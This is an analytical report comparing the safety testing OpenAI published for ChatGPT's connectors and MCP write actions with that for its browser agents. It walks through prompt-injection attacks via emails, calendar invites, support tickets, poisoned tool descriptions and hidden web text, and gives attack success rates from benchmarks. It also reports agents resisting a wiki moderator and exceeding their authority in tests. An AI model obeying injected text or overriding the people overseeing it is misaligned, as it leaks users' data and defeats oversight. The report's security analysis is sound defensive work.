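Write access also gives attackers another way to extract data, which matters more as OpenAI restricts browsing. ShadowLeak relied on getting ChatGPT to open a suspicious address, whereas Miyamura's attack only needed it to send an ordinary email. A filter for hostile websites won't catch that email, because it leaves through the user's own mail service. The files stolen in AgentForger left the same way, so those thefts also relied on write access, even though ChatGPT only had to read the files to obtain them.

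Data can also leak through calendar events and support tickets, not only email. Malwarebytes' *Malicious Google Calendar invites could expose private data* (2026) describes an attack on Gemini in which a planted instruction makes the assistant create a new event and write the details of all the user's meetings into it. If the attacker can see the event, they get the data without any message being sent. Willison (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, covers a similar attack through Atlassian's MCP server. A stranger submits a support ticket with hidden instructions, an employee has an AI assistant process it, and the assistant copies internal data into the ticket or alters internal records. That test didn't use ChatGPT, but ChatGPT has been able to create Jira issues since December 2025, so if a user lets it process tickets from the public, it matters who can read what it writes back.

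Writes are easier for a defender to notice than leaks through read-only tools. ChatGPT can ask the user before sending an email, and the email may afterwards be in the sent folder. A leak through a read-only tool may leave the user with nothing to find. Write access therefore doesn't always make an attack easier, but it increases the harm if the attack succeeds.

### How often models obey a poisoned tool

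These attacks all began with text that ChatGPT read in a page, file, email or link. An attacker who runs an MCP server can also put instructions in a tool's description, which researchers call tool poisoning. The model reads the descriptions of the available tools before choosing one, so a poisoned description can affect what it does with other tools even if the model never calls that tool.

In *MCPTox* (2025), Wang and colleagues tested 20 AI models and configurations against hidden malicious instructions, using 1,312 test cases built on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, in 72.8% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. Attacks also failed without a refusal when a model ignored the hidden instruction or carried it out wrongly. More capable models were often more vulnerable, which the researchers attribute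 to their being better at following instructions.

These figures apply only loosely to ChatGPT. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers tested them outside ChatGPT, without its confirmations or OpenAI's review of directory apps. In a workspace, the frozen snapshot would also block a poisoned description added after an administrator's approval, but not one that was already there. The test most closely resembles a Plus subscriber in 2025 connecting an unfamiliar server in developer mode, and ChatGPT would have asked even that user to approve writes. The results are better evidence that models don't reject hostile tool descriptions on their own than of how often ChatGPT users would be harmed.

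### Harm outside demonstrations

At least one ChatGPT user had an unwanted write with no sign of an attacker. In 2023 someone posted on Reddit that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue "out of the blue", in the words of Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*. The user had Chat with Code and a link-reading plugin switched on. The damage was trivial, but the incident led OpenAI to remove Chat with Code a few hours after the case reached the front page of Hacker News, because the plugin didn't ask users to confirm its actions. Rehberger's earlier warnings had not led to its removal.

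Malicious MCP servers have also appeared in actual use. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an unofficial server for sending email through the Postmark service, was secretly copying every message to an outside address. Earlier versions had worked properly, and the author added the copying in an update. Users normally ran this server on their own machines, while ChatGPT connects only to remote servers, so a ChatGPT user would have been affected only if someone had hosted it for her. A confirmation prompt wouldn't have helped, because ChatGPT could have shown her the right recipient and text, and the server would have added the extra copy after she approved.

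In June 2025, the work-management company Asana took its official MCP server offline to fix a bug that could have exposed one organisation's data to users at another. The exposure would have required neither malicious intent by Asana nor an injected instruction. OpenAI advises choosing official servers, which would have protected a customer from postmark-mcp but not from this bug.

Radware and Zenity don't report any real victims of ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent or AgentForger, and TechRadar says no abuse of AgentForger had come to light. The lack of reported victims is fairly reassuring for AgentForger, because a malicious agent would leave schedules and sent messages behind. It is less reassuring for ShadowLeak, because neither the victim nor her employer could have seen the theft, and OpenAI would have had to find it in its own records.

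OpenAI's agents caused real trouble in 2026, but it is hard to connect that trouble to linked apps. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reports that they made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months and resisted a moderator's efforts to remove their posts. In September OpenAI published six incidents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 26 September it had also notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*). In October it published four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of the four as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI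 discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

These incidents should count as failures of connected apps only if there is evidence that an agent used an account somebody had linked to ChatGPT. A public wiki, for example, can accept edits without one. *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (Willison, 2026) describes an account takeover that doesn't belong here either, because the flaw was in ChatGPT's own web page. The wiki case is still relevant to anyone deciding which scopes to grant. The agents kept making changes that the site's moderator was trying to undo, and an agent that did this with write access to a company's customer database could do far more damage than it did to a small wiki.

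## How much checking connectors and browser agents each received

In September 2025, ChatGPT could make changes in other services either through web pages, using ChatGPT agent, or through custom MCP servers in developer mode.

Some information about how connectors and browser agents were checked is public: the safety tests OpenAI published, who else took part, the limits at launch, who reviewed third-party tools, and what researchers, journalists and regulators did.

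| Measure | Browser agents | Connectors and apps that can write |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety tests at release | System cards for Operator and ChatGPT agent, with scores for prompt injection and confirmations | No dedicated tests known for developer mode, its October 2025 extension or the March 2026 write actions, but injection scores for the models underneath; dedicated tests for dots in September 2026 |
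| Testing by outside bodies | Security firms before ChatGPT agent's release; a US government institute after it | An outside company's injection tests of the underlying model in 2026; outside testers for dots |
| Limits at launch | Paid plans only, supervision on sensitive sites, some tasks refused | Developer mode off until the user enabled it, with a confirmation for each write; March write actions off by default |
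| Review of third-party tools | No review of ordinary websites, though OpenAI blocks some | OpenAI reviews directory apps but not custom servers |
| Independent security research | Yes | Yes |
| Press attention | Coverage exists, but no sound count | Coverage exists, but no sound count |
| Action by regulators | No basis for a comparison | No basis for a comparison |

Browser agents received more published testing and more government testing, while connectors received more review of third-party tools and had some tighter limits at launch.

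### What OpenAI published about its browser agents

OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025 as a "research preview" for Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, according to Willison. It published a system card for Operator and added a shorter document with new scores when it replaced the model in May.

In that addendum, OpenAI (2025) reported that the new model was susceptible to prompt injection in 20% of test cases, down from 23% for the first version. These figures measure the model alone, without Operator's monitor, which examined each screenshot and paused the agent if anything looked suspicious. OpenAI called this monitor the primary layer of defence, but the addendum gives no new score for it.

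The new model asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases where it should have, up from 92%, and in all of the test's financial transactions. OpenAI also checked nine scenarios by hand to see whether Operator would leak private data, and judged the remaining risk low. Operator refused banking transactions and required the user to watch it work on sites such as email services.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, and its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) has the same date. The card compares the agent with both versions of Operator. Higher scores are better in every row below.

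| What the model had to do | First Operator | Second Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore irrelevant instructions on a web page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resist leaking data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resist fetching data and then leaking it | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Ask for confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refuse high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |

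ChatGPT agent did worse than the second Operator on four of the five tests, and OpenAI released it to far more people. The model failed a third of the time in the hardest injection test, in which an attacker tried to make the agent find sensitive information and then send it out, as in several of the attacks on connected mailboxes. These scores also leave out the other defences, so they show where the model was weak but not how often an attack on the finished product would have worked.

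The score depended heavily on the attacks OpenAI chose. On synthetic examples in the agent's text browser, the model ignored 99.5% of the malicious or irrelevant instructions. On scenarios that testers had found while attacking the visual browser, the figure was 95%, and it was much lower for the two kinds of data theft.

OpenAI tested the most serious confirmations separately. The agent asked for confirmation in 100% of cases before editing document permissions or making financial transactions, and in 99.9% before sending high-stakes messages. OpenAI considered the overall figure of 91% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures came from flaws in the test. The agent also passed all eight tasks with a high risk of sharing private data by mistake, though eight are too few to rule out a fairly common error.

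OpenAI launched the agent with some limits aimed directly at prompt injection. It switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that an attacker couldn't steal from it, and restricted what the agent's command-line terminal could fetch. When the agent was working in a logged-in email or bank account, it paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

Before release, OpenAI's staff and several cybersecurity organisations attacked the agent with prompt injections. OpenAI doesn't name the organisations or publish the attacks they found, and says that publishing the attacks would help attackers. The testing it describes in most detail concerned biological weapons. Sixteen specialists with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, and 16 of these submissions exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. VentureBeat presented those 16 submissions as evidence of how agents handle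 "real-world interactions", which makes the testing sound more relevant to email and web pages than it was.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested the agent built into its Atlas browser. OpenAI published it on 22 December, when people were already using Atlas. The company had trained a language model to attack the agent. This attacker proposed an injection, received a simulation of how the agent would reason and act, and revised the attack before trying again. In one example, it planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to her chief executive when she had asked for an out-of-office reply.

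OpenAI then trained the Atlas agent against the attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after the training, so readers can't tell how much safer Atlas became. The post shows that OpenAI was still testing Atlas near the end of the year, eight months before it retired the browser in August 2026. But the evidence that browser agents came with detailed published tests comes mainly from Operator and ChatGPT agent.

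### What the government institutes tested

Two government bodies examined ChatGPT agent under voluntary agreements with OpenAI: America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). As described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), only CAISI's work dealt mainly with the agent's security.

CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, and attacked it after release. It found two new vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using in a session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. At first CAISI thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but it then combined the flaws with a prompt injection in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

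OpenAI had already tested the agent itself and hired security firms, but CAISI still found a serious flaw, which is good evidence for the value of outside testing. However, CAISI found the flaw after release, so the public briefly used a product that contained it.

Starting in May 2025, UK AISI tested whether people could get round the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. It had access to tools and internal information that an ordinary attacker would lack, and it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some covered settings that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. Those settings could matter for other kinds of misuse too, but the project didn't test whether a stranger's email could take over the agent.

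OpenAI published this account on 12 September 2025, the same day that EdisonWatch announced its calendar attack on developer mode. The account describes no government test of developer mode. CAISI and UK AISI also tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists their work under biology and cybersecurity in its contents.

The AI Agent Index, a database hosted by MIT, lists four outside groups that tested GPT-5. SecureBio examined biological risks, Pattern Labs examined cyberattacks, METR assessed the model's ability to work autonomously, and Apollo Research checked whether it deliberately underperformed in tests. These topics don't include an assistant sending the wrong file from a user's linked account.

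### What came with each release of write access

There is no known system card dedicated to developer mode, its extension to workspaces in October 2025, or the write actions of March 2026.

OpenAI released developer mode with a documentation page and a forum post, but no entry in the release notes for personal plans. It announced both the October extension and the March write actions in the Business change log. The March entry described what the actions could do and how administrators could enable them, and linked to help pages about the apps, but mentioned no safety test.

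The release notes for personal plans don't have an entry for 13 March either, but that is weak evidence of a quiet launch because OpenAI announced those actions for workspaces, and the workspace notes were the natural place to list them. The missing entry for developer mode is harder to explain because Plus and Pro users were the first to get it.

OpenAI sometimes mentions security work in its release notes. When it let people text their dots in October 2026, it said that it and Linq, the company that carries the messages, had done "extensive penetration testing" with OpenAI's models and outside security firms. The lack of any such mention in March is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI did no testing, but not proof, because companies do plenty of testing that they never announce.

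OpenAI says in its help article on custom servers that it performs "red-teaming, monitoring, and warnings for write actions". The article gives no further details, such as when the red-teaming took place, whether it covered custom servers as well as OpenAI's own apps, or how many attacks succeeded. An administrator deciding whether to enable a delete action therefore can't tell from the article how hard the system was to break.

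OpenAI reviews the apps in its directory, but nobody reviews the websites that a browser agent visits, although OpenAI blocked ChatGPT agent from some sites associated with harmful or illegal activity. The app review doesn't cover custom servers, which were the only part of ChatGPT's connector system with general write access in September 2025, so it didn't protect the users who were most exposed then.

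The launch limits are harder to rank. Developer mode required confirmation before every write by default, whereas ChatGPT agent relied partly on the model to identify when confirmation was needed. The March actions stayed off until someone in charge turned them on, a stricter limit than any OpenAI placed on ChatGPT agent for Plus subscribers. But developer mode didn't restrict the kinds of tool a server could offer, while OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse account transfers and required users to supervise it in their mailboxes.

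### Tests of the models behind the connectors

The best evidence that OpenAI checked connectors is in its models' system cards. An app sends its results to a model as text, so a test of whether the model follows instructions in that text is directly relevant to connectors, even if OpenAI ran it for a different release.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out on 7 August, about a month before developer mode. OpenAI tested GPT-5 against injections in web pages, in code and in the results of tool calls, and it gave connectors as an example of the last kind. It also added a defence outside the model. Once ChatGPT had used a connector, its browsing tool could open only stored copies of web pages, so that it couldn't send private data to a live site. This limit was sensible for connectors that only read, but it could not stop data from leaving through a write action, which is how the calendar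 attack worked a month later.

The March write actions came even sooner after a test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), dated 5 March, eight days before their release, gives separate scores for prompt injections in connectors and in function calls. The table combines these scores with later results. The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the security vendor NeuralTrust, which describes the function-call test as also covering search.

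| Model | Resisted injections in connectors | Resisted injections in function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.979 | 0.996 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.998 | 0.978 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.963 | No score in the card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Test retired | Test retired |

By these numbers, the model available in March 2026 resisted 99.8% of the attacks through connectors. OpenAI probably tested ChatGPT against malicious email before giving it write access to Outlook, since it notes that the improvement was in email connectors.

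But the score is a poor guide to what a new attacker could do. OpenAI took the test cases for both scores from the same data it used to train the model, and it acknowledges that the scores don't measure how well the model handles new attacks. A student who practises on half of a question bank can do well on an exam drawn from the other half and still struggle with unfamiliar questions.

The scores moved in both directions. OpenAI reported 0.963 for GPT-5.5 in April, so the share of successful attacks rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. A month later, people building workspace agents could choose GPT-5.5 to run them. Small changes between cards deserve caution. OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 Thinking a connector score of 0.781 in March and 0.649 in April, so either the test or the model version had changed.

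Attackers who can adapt do much better than a fixed list of known attacks. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a successful indirect injection against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-5.1 Thinking had a perfect score on the function-call test. The results don't contradict each other, because the scenarios were different and GPT-Red could try many times, but the perfect score would have been badly misleading on its own.

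GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same gap. It had a perfect connector score, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that attackers with 15 attempts at a scenario succeeded 27.0% of the time in tests by the security company Gray Swan. The rate for GPT-6 Astra was 8.5%. The benchmark used 1,810 attacks across coding, computer use and tool use, so it doesn't measure connectors alone. The number of attempts makes a large difference, because an attack with a 2.1% chance of working each time has about a 27% chance of working at least once in 15 independent tries.

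In the same card, OpenAI retired its connector and function-call tests because recent models "saturated" them, meaning they scored too well for the tests to tell them apart. This reason is convincing for connectors, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 1.000, but less so for function calls, where NeuralTrust's figure for the same model is 0.910. OpenAI doesn't give a final score for Astra on either test. The replacement test uses attacks generated by GPT-Red. Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new test is harder and therefore more useful, but it replaces the only published score specific to connectors.

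Prompt injection is only one of the dangers OpenAI warned about. The cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 report how often the model asked the user to confirm, but OpenAI measured this during computer use, when the model operates a screen. GPT-5.5 asked before every financial transaction in the test, before 98% of high-stakes messages and in 94% of general cases. The cards also report how well the model avoids accidentally destroying a user's work, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.90, but OpenAI developed those tests for coding agents.

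The lack of a score for connector confirmations mattered less when ChatGPT asked for confirmation before every write by default. It now asks only before riskier writes, so the relevant score would be the share of harmful writes it lets through without asking.

The GPT-6 card describes a test in which OpenAI put the model in realistic applications for email, messaging, project management and sales, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking records, and counted how often it did something the user hadn't authorised. With its confirmation rules in place, GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 8.0%. The rates for unauthorised messages to outsiders were 1.4% and 8.4%. OpenAI made the cases difficult on purpose, so these figures don't estimate how often unauthorised actions happen in practice.

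Most of what this test measures would matter just as much to someone using the Gmail app, but the model did the tasks through a browser or a computer screen. OpenAI included conversations with connected plugins in another test, which examined whether the model avoided harmful actions when users made unsafe requests. That test covers misuse by users and provides less evidence about mistakes or attacks that harm them.

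### Researchers, journalists and regulators

Independent researchers gave serious attention to both connectors and browser agents. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* showed that a determined attacker could get past Operator's prompt injection monitor, which OpenAI considered the most important defence. Radware, Zenity and EdisonWatch developed attacks on connectors.

But they generally did their work after release and without the access that CAISI had. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on deep research that outside researchers had reported, and the description matches ShadowLeak. OpenAI put the attack's success rate at 50% in testing, while Radware had reported 100% for ShadowLeak. Either rate would be alarming for an attack that needs only an email. Different wording or a later version of the model could explain the difference.

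Press attention is the easiest measure to misjudge. VentureBeat covered both the testing of ChatGPT agent and the launch of developer mode. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* covered Radware's research on connectors. These articles show that journalists noticed both products, but not which got more attention, because the articles someone finds depend on what they search for.

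A fair count of safety coverage would use the same outlets, the same number of days after each launch, and a rule for what counts as safety coverage. It would also have to adjust for the size of the launch, since ChatGPT agent was a major product and developer mode was a setting for programmers. Without such a count, a claim that the press ignored write access is only an impression.

Regulation doesn't separate connectors from browser agents either. CAISI and UK AISI tested OpenAI's systems by agreement and did not order the company to change anything. Regional limits are an indirect sign that a company has legal rules in mind, but they don't consistently distinguish browsers from connectors. The GitHub connector and dots both had regional limits at launch, but OpenAI doesn't restrict custom servers by region.

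### Whether the comparison is fair

OpenAI usually publishes system cards for models. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists documents for GPT-6 Cyber, ChatGPT Images 2.6 and GPT-6.1 Terra among its latest entries. Operator and ChatGPT agent each introduced a new model, so they would probably have had a card anyway. Developer mode gave existing models more tools to call, so its lack of a card may reflect how OpenAI organises its publications more than how worried it was.

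The two routes also overlapped, because ChatGPT agent could use connectors. OpenAI listed connector data among the things an attacker might steal from the agent through an injection, and AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists custom connectors as the agent's way of supporting MCP. Some of OpenAI's work on its browser agent must therefore have helped people who used connectors.

These are good reasons not to assume that a missing system card means no testing was done. But the gap remains, because a new tool can create a danger even if the model stays the same. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends testing connectors, uploads and browsing tools as well as the underlying model. In the case of AgentForger, for example, a test that only fed hostile text to the model would probably have missed the flaws in the agent builder.

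OpenAI departed from the pattern with dots. They run on GPT-6 Astra, which already had a system card, but OpenAI added an appendix about dots on 29 September 2026, the day it announced them. OpenAI tested whether malicious emails could make a dot disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments, which is the most important danger for an agent that reads a mailbox all day. In each of 100 trials, a dot received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks written by GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red kept rewriting a single email in response to what the dot did, and failed in all 2,638 attempts.

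This is far better evidence than a score on familiar attacks, but it doesn't rule out occasional breaches. If 3% of such mailboxes led to a breach, OpenAI would still have had about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 trials. A real attacker may also use an attack that GPT-Red didn't produce.

People from inside and outside OpenAI then tried to hijack dots by posing as colleagues, shops and other automated agents. The testers mostly failed to get data out, but they found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and in when dots asked for approval. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules and retested some scenarios, including some where the user had told the dot never to ask. OpenAI was still working on known vulnerabilities at launch. It considered them acceptable because the attacks needed a lot of preparation and were often hard to repeat.

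The tests without an attacker were less reassuring. OpenAI gave dots a series of related jobs in which the limits of their authority changed, often without anyone telling them. Dots moderately exceeded their authority in 8.6% of cases with five jobs between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. None of the violations was severe, and they typically involved carrying information from one task to another or editing a shared document.

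No comparable published test is known for the June 2026 release that let ordinary subscribers send email from ChatGPT. Users decide whether to send each draft, so they can catch mistakes first. But they can still receive the same malicious email.

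## Whether actions through connectors needed less checking

OpenAI published less testing of connectors than of browser agents, but this would matter little if connectors were safer to begin with. OpenAI isn't known to have argued this in full. Most of the argument can be assembled from its documents and from research on AI agents:

1. A tool call can do only what its function allows. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, write that a predefined set of functions makes an agent more reliable and safer, while an agent that works through screens may stumble on privileged or destructive controls.
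2. The linked account's permissions and the organisation's administrators limit the call further, according to OpenAI's security whitepaper.
3. The user can inspect the inputs before the call runs, as OpenAI tells people in developer mode to do.
4. Developer mode was for people who understood the risk. This is also OpenAI's description.
5. People can undo most of what ChatGPT does in their accounts. This premise is a reconstruction of what a defender would probably add.

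### How narrow a tool is

The first premise holds up well for a server with a few narrow tools, because there is no need to test whether an agent will misuse an ability the tools don't give it. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 729 tasks in three business systems. One of the systems, ServiceNow, lets an administrator act as another user. Agents working through web pages managed this in 95% of attempts, because it takes two clicks. Agents using an MCP server never did, because none of its 83 tools offered it.

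But MCP doesn't limit how broad a function can be. Bechard and colleagues also tried a single general tool that could send any request to the system's API. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 32.9% with the ready-made tools to 73.5% with the general one. Anyone who builds a custom server therefore has a good reason to offer broad tools, and a broad tool removes most of the protection that the premise relies on. The server's operator also writes the labels, so users can't rely on them to know how much a tool can do.

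Even narrow tools can have effects that nobody planned. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent created and ran a script on the server to reach data that no tool exposed. In another case, an agent that had to order an iPad found no tool for ordering and instead created a harmless support ticket that nobody had asked for.

A defender can reply that a person can at least read a list of functions, which she can't do for a website. If she sees a tool that runs scripts, she can switch it off or refuse the server. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) gives this reply some support. It tested whether attacks on flaws in web applications still worked when an AI agent passed on the requests, and found that the interface's design mattered more than the choice of agent. Some attacks failed even where the interface supported the legitimate task, because the attacker's text never reached the application. But the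 designs that blocked the most attacks also lost a lot of useful functionality.

Lighter checking is therefore reasonable for a short, known list of narrow functions. Developer mode accepted any list.

### Who sets the limits

Besides limiting who can receive email, an Enterprise administrator can restrict file sharing to the company's own domain, or let ChatGPT fetch GitHub issues only from the company's own repositories. ChatGPT's software enforces these rules, and the model receives them in advance so it can explain why a request won't work. If a company has claimed its email domain, OpenAI also stops employees from linking the company's SharePoint to a personal ChatGPT account.

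Permissions determine which records ChatGPT can change, but not whether a change is correct. A sales manager may need to edit every customer's record, so her permissions would let ChatGPT make a wrong edit to any of them. The limits can also loosen over time, because if an administrator allows both read and write actions for an app, ChatGPT also enables any actions the developer adds later, unless the administrator changes that setting.

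Still, connectors have an advantage here, because an app can hold a read-only token, while a browser agent usually gets everything the login allows. Bechard and colleagues similarly consider the credential the most important control for agents that run commands, because an account with limited rights limits every command the agent might try. This is probably the strongest of the five premises, but it applies only when someone has restricted the account.

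### What the user can see

A tool call shows its exact inputs, but it may be hard to tell from them what the call will do. Suppose a support manager approves a call to `close_tickets` with the input `status: "waiting"`. The call is quick to read, but it could close three tickets or three thousand. If a browser agent worked through the same tickets one page at a time, she would have many chances to notice and stop it.

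Zhang and colleagues, whose comparison supports the first premise, also make this objection. They note that agents using programming interfaces often work out of sight, while people can follow a screen agent step by step and intervene. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the same combination of precise inputs and high-impact operations. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a theoretical paper, recommends a larger safety margin for command-line agents than for screen agents because their actions can be more destructive. A tool that edits thousands of records poses the same risk, even if it isn't a command line.

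Good design can make the effects of connector actions visible. A server can offer a preview that returns the number of tickets and a few examples before anything changes. Organisations can also review actions afterwards in OpenAI's compliance logs, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days. The logs record both the request to an app and its response, usually within 30 minutes. But a preview exists only if the server's developer builds one, and the logs record a change too late to stop it. A browser agent's work is visible as it happens, but few people will watch it for ten minutes.

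### Who took the risk, and what they could undo

Any Plus subscriber could switch on developer mode, whether or not they were a programmer. The hidden switch and the need for a server's address may well have kept most casual users away, but OpenAI hasn't published how many people turned the mode on or what they did with it. Either way, the people whose data is at stake, such as a shop's customers, didn't choose the risk.

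Even if the premise were sound, it would apply only to developer mode and couldn't justify lighter checking of the June 2026 release that let ordinary subscribers send email from ChatGPT.

The claim that most actions can be undone may be true if one counts actions. A user can change a task's status back, delete a draft, and often restore an earlier version of a file. But a user can't undo an email that the recipient has already read. OpenAI's guide to prompt injection describes an attacker whose email gets an agent to find and share the user's bank statements. Disconnecting the app afterward wouldn't take the statements back from the attacker.

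OpenAI can reply that it designed its confirmations around this difference, since actions that are hard to undo are among the most likely to trigger one. This is sensible for honest mistakes but works less well against attackers, who choose which action to attempt and will rarely choose one the user can reverse. The share of all actions that users can undo is therefore a poor measure of safety, which depends on how often the worst actions get through.

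### What browser agents add

Browser agents have two extra problems: they read whatever a page contains, and they may be able to act in every account the user is signed in to. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes an attack on Perplexity's Comet by the security team at Brave, which makes a competing browser. The team hid instructions in a web page, for example as white text on a white background. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, it could follow those instructions to fetch a one-time password from her email or open her bank's website.

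Browsers normally use a rule called the same-origin policy to stop one website from reading another's data. The rule doesn't help when an agent visits both sites as the user. A set of connectors has a similar weakness when one tool reads mail and another sends data out, but the user has at least chosen each connection, whereas she may not remember every site she is signed in to.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested browser agents by giving attackers up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks and letting them revise the attack after each failure. Against GPT-5.5, the original attacks worked on 0.49% of tasks and the revised ones on 65.23%. The revised attacks worked on 28.52% of tasks where the agent had to change something in an application and 81.43% of those where a false answer was enough. For Claude Sonnet 5, the two figures were 7.90% and 40.57%. Models therefore seem better at refusing malicious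 changes than at ignoring malicious information, but attackers who could keep trying still got GPT-5.5 to make more than a quarter of the changes.

Newer models have become much better at ignoring tricks that depend on the page itself, such as fake pop-ups. In *ANGLER* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with such tricks at most 5.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at most 2.3%. But direct prompt injection still succeeded against both models in about a third of cases. Connectors never exposed models to page tricks, which browser agents now largely resist, but they do show models text written by strangers, so prompt injection remains a danger for both connectors and browser agents.

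OpenAI could reasonably skip some tests for connectors, such as whether the model clicks the right button. It had less reason to skip tests of whether a stranger's email can make ChatGPT misuse a tool, or whether the model picks the right record. Good results in a browser don't guarantee good results on these tests. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites a fall in the success rate of browser prompt injections from 49.36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6. It also cites research in which safety training on text didn't carry over to tool calls.

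### Which route works better

If tool calls were much more reliable than clicking, that would be another reason to check them less. Studies comparing the two have had different results, largely because their agents had different tools.

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four simulated online shops and gave agents 91 tasks, from finding a product to completing a purchase. Agents with MCP tools finished slightly more tasks than agents that browsed, and took 62 seconds on average instead of 291. But GPT-4.1 completed every purchasing task by browsing and only 73% of them through MCP. The browsing agents read each page's structure as text and didn't use screenshots.

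In *MCPWorld* (2025), by contrast, agents that used only the screen did much better than agents that had only MCP tools, and agents with both did best, at 75%. Bechard and colleagues also found that browser agents did far better than agents with ready-made MCP tools, but replacing those tools with one general tool almost closed the gap.

| Study | Tasks | Success through tools | Success through pages or screens |
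|---|---|---|---|
| Steiner and colleagues | Shopping in four simulated shops | 62% | 57% |
| *MCPWorld* | Using computer applications | 53% | 71% |
| Bechard and colleagues, ready-made MCP tools, four models | Office work in three business systems | 33–39% | 69–80% |
| Bechard and colleagues, one general tool, two models | The same | 74–79% | 72–80% |

The ready-made tools did badly partly because many of them couldn't do the task. Many let the agent fill in only some of a record's fields, so it couldn't finish the job even with the right tool. On the 444 tasks that every type of agent could in principle complete, the MCP agents succeeded 52–60% of the time and the browser agents 70–79%.

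Other comparisons show how much the choice of tasks matters. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), agents using a command line beat every screen agent on 45 phone tasks, but the researchers had picked tasks that suit a command line. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) found that each approach won on some kinds of work, and that GPT-5.4 using a screen clearly beat the stronger GPT-5.5 using commands and prepared skills. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) found the two approaches within four points of each other. Its tasks involved moving through 3D scenes and picking out objects, which is very different from editing a customer's record, but the paper also cites a recent benchmark in which the strongest agents do at least as well through screens as through programming interfaces.

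Agents increasingly combine MCP tools with screen control. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that adding MCP tools to screen agents made most models more accurate and reduced the number of steps. An agent with both can make mistakes with either, so its developer has more to test.

The success rates above don't measure safety, because an agent can complete the requested task and also change something it shouldn't have. Bechard and colleagues checked the requests from 2,914 runs with MCP tools and 2,911 runs with a command line for such changes, and found few unintended writes. This is some reassurance about accidental changes, but they didn't audit the browser agents in the same way or include any attacks. To support a claim that connectors are safer, a test would need to run the same attacks on the same model through both routes, and no published test is known to do this.

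### One refund, done both ways

VentureBeat reported that in OpenAI's launch demonstration of developer mode, ChatGPT issued a refund through Stripe and then used a Zapier connector to notify the customer in a Slack message. Suppose a shop assistant asks ChatGPT to refund Maria Lopez $40 of a $400 order and tell her about it.

With tools, ChatGPT searches for the customer, finds her payment, calls a refund tool and then calls a messaging tool. Under developer mode's default settings, it asks the shop assistant to confirm the refund and, separately, the message. The refund's inputs might be `payment: "p-7731"` and `amount: 4000`. The amount is right if the server counts in cents. But if the shop has two customers called Maria Lopez, the shop assistant can't tell from the payment number which of them will get the money.

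With a browser, the agent opens the shop's payments page, finds the order, clicks "Refund" and types the amount. It then opens Slack and writes the message. The agent can see the customer's name and the order on the payments page, and perhaps a notice that somebody has already refunded it. But the same login may let the agent change the shop's bank details or download its customer list, neither of which this job requires.

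| What could go wrong | With tools | With a browser |
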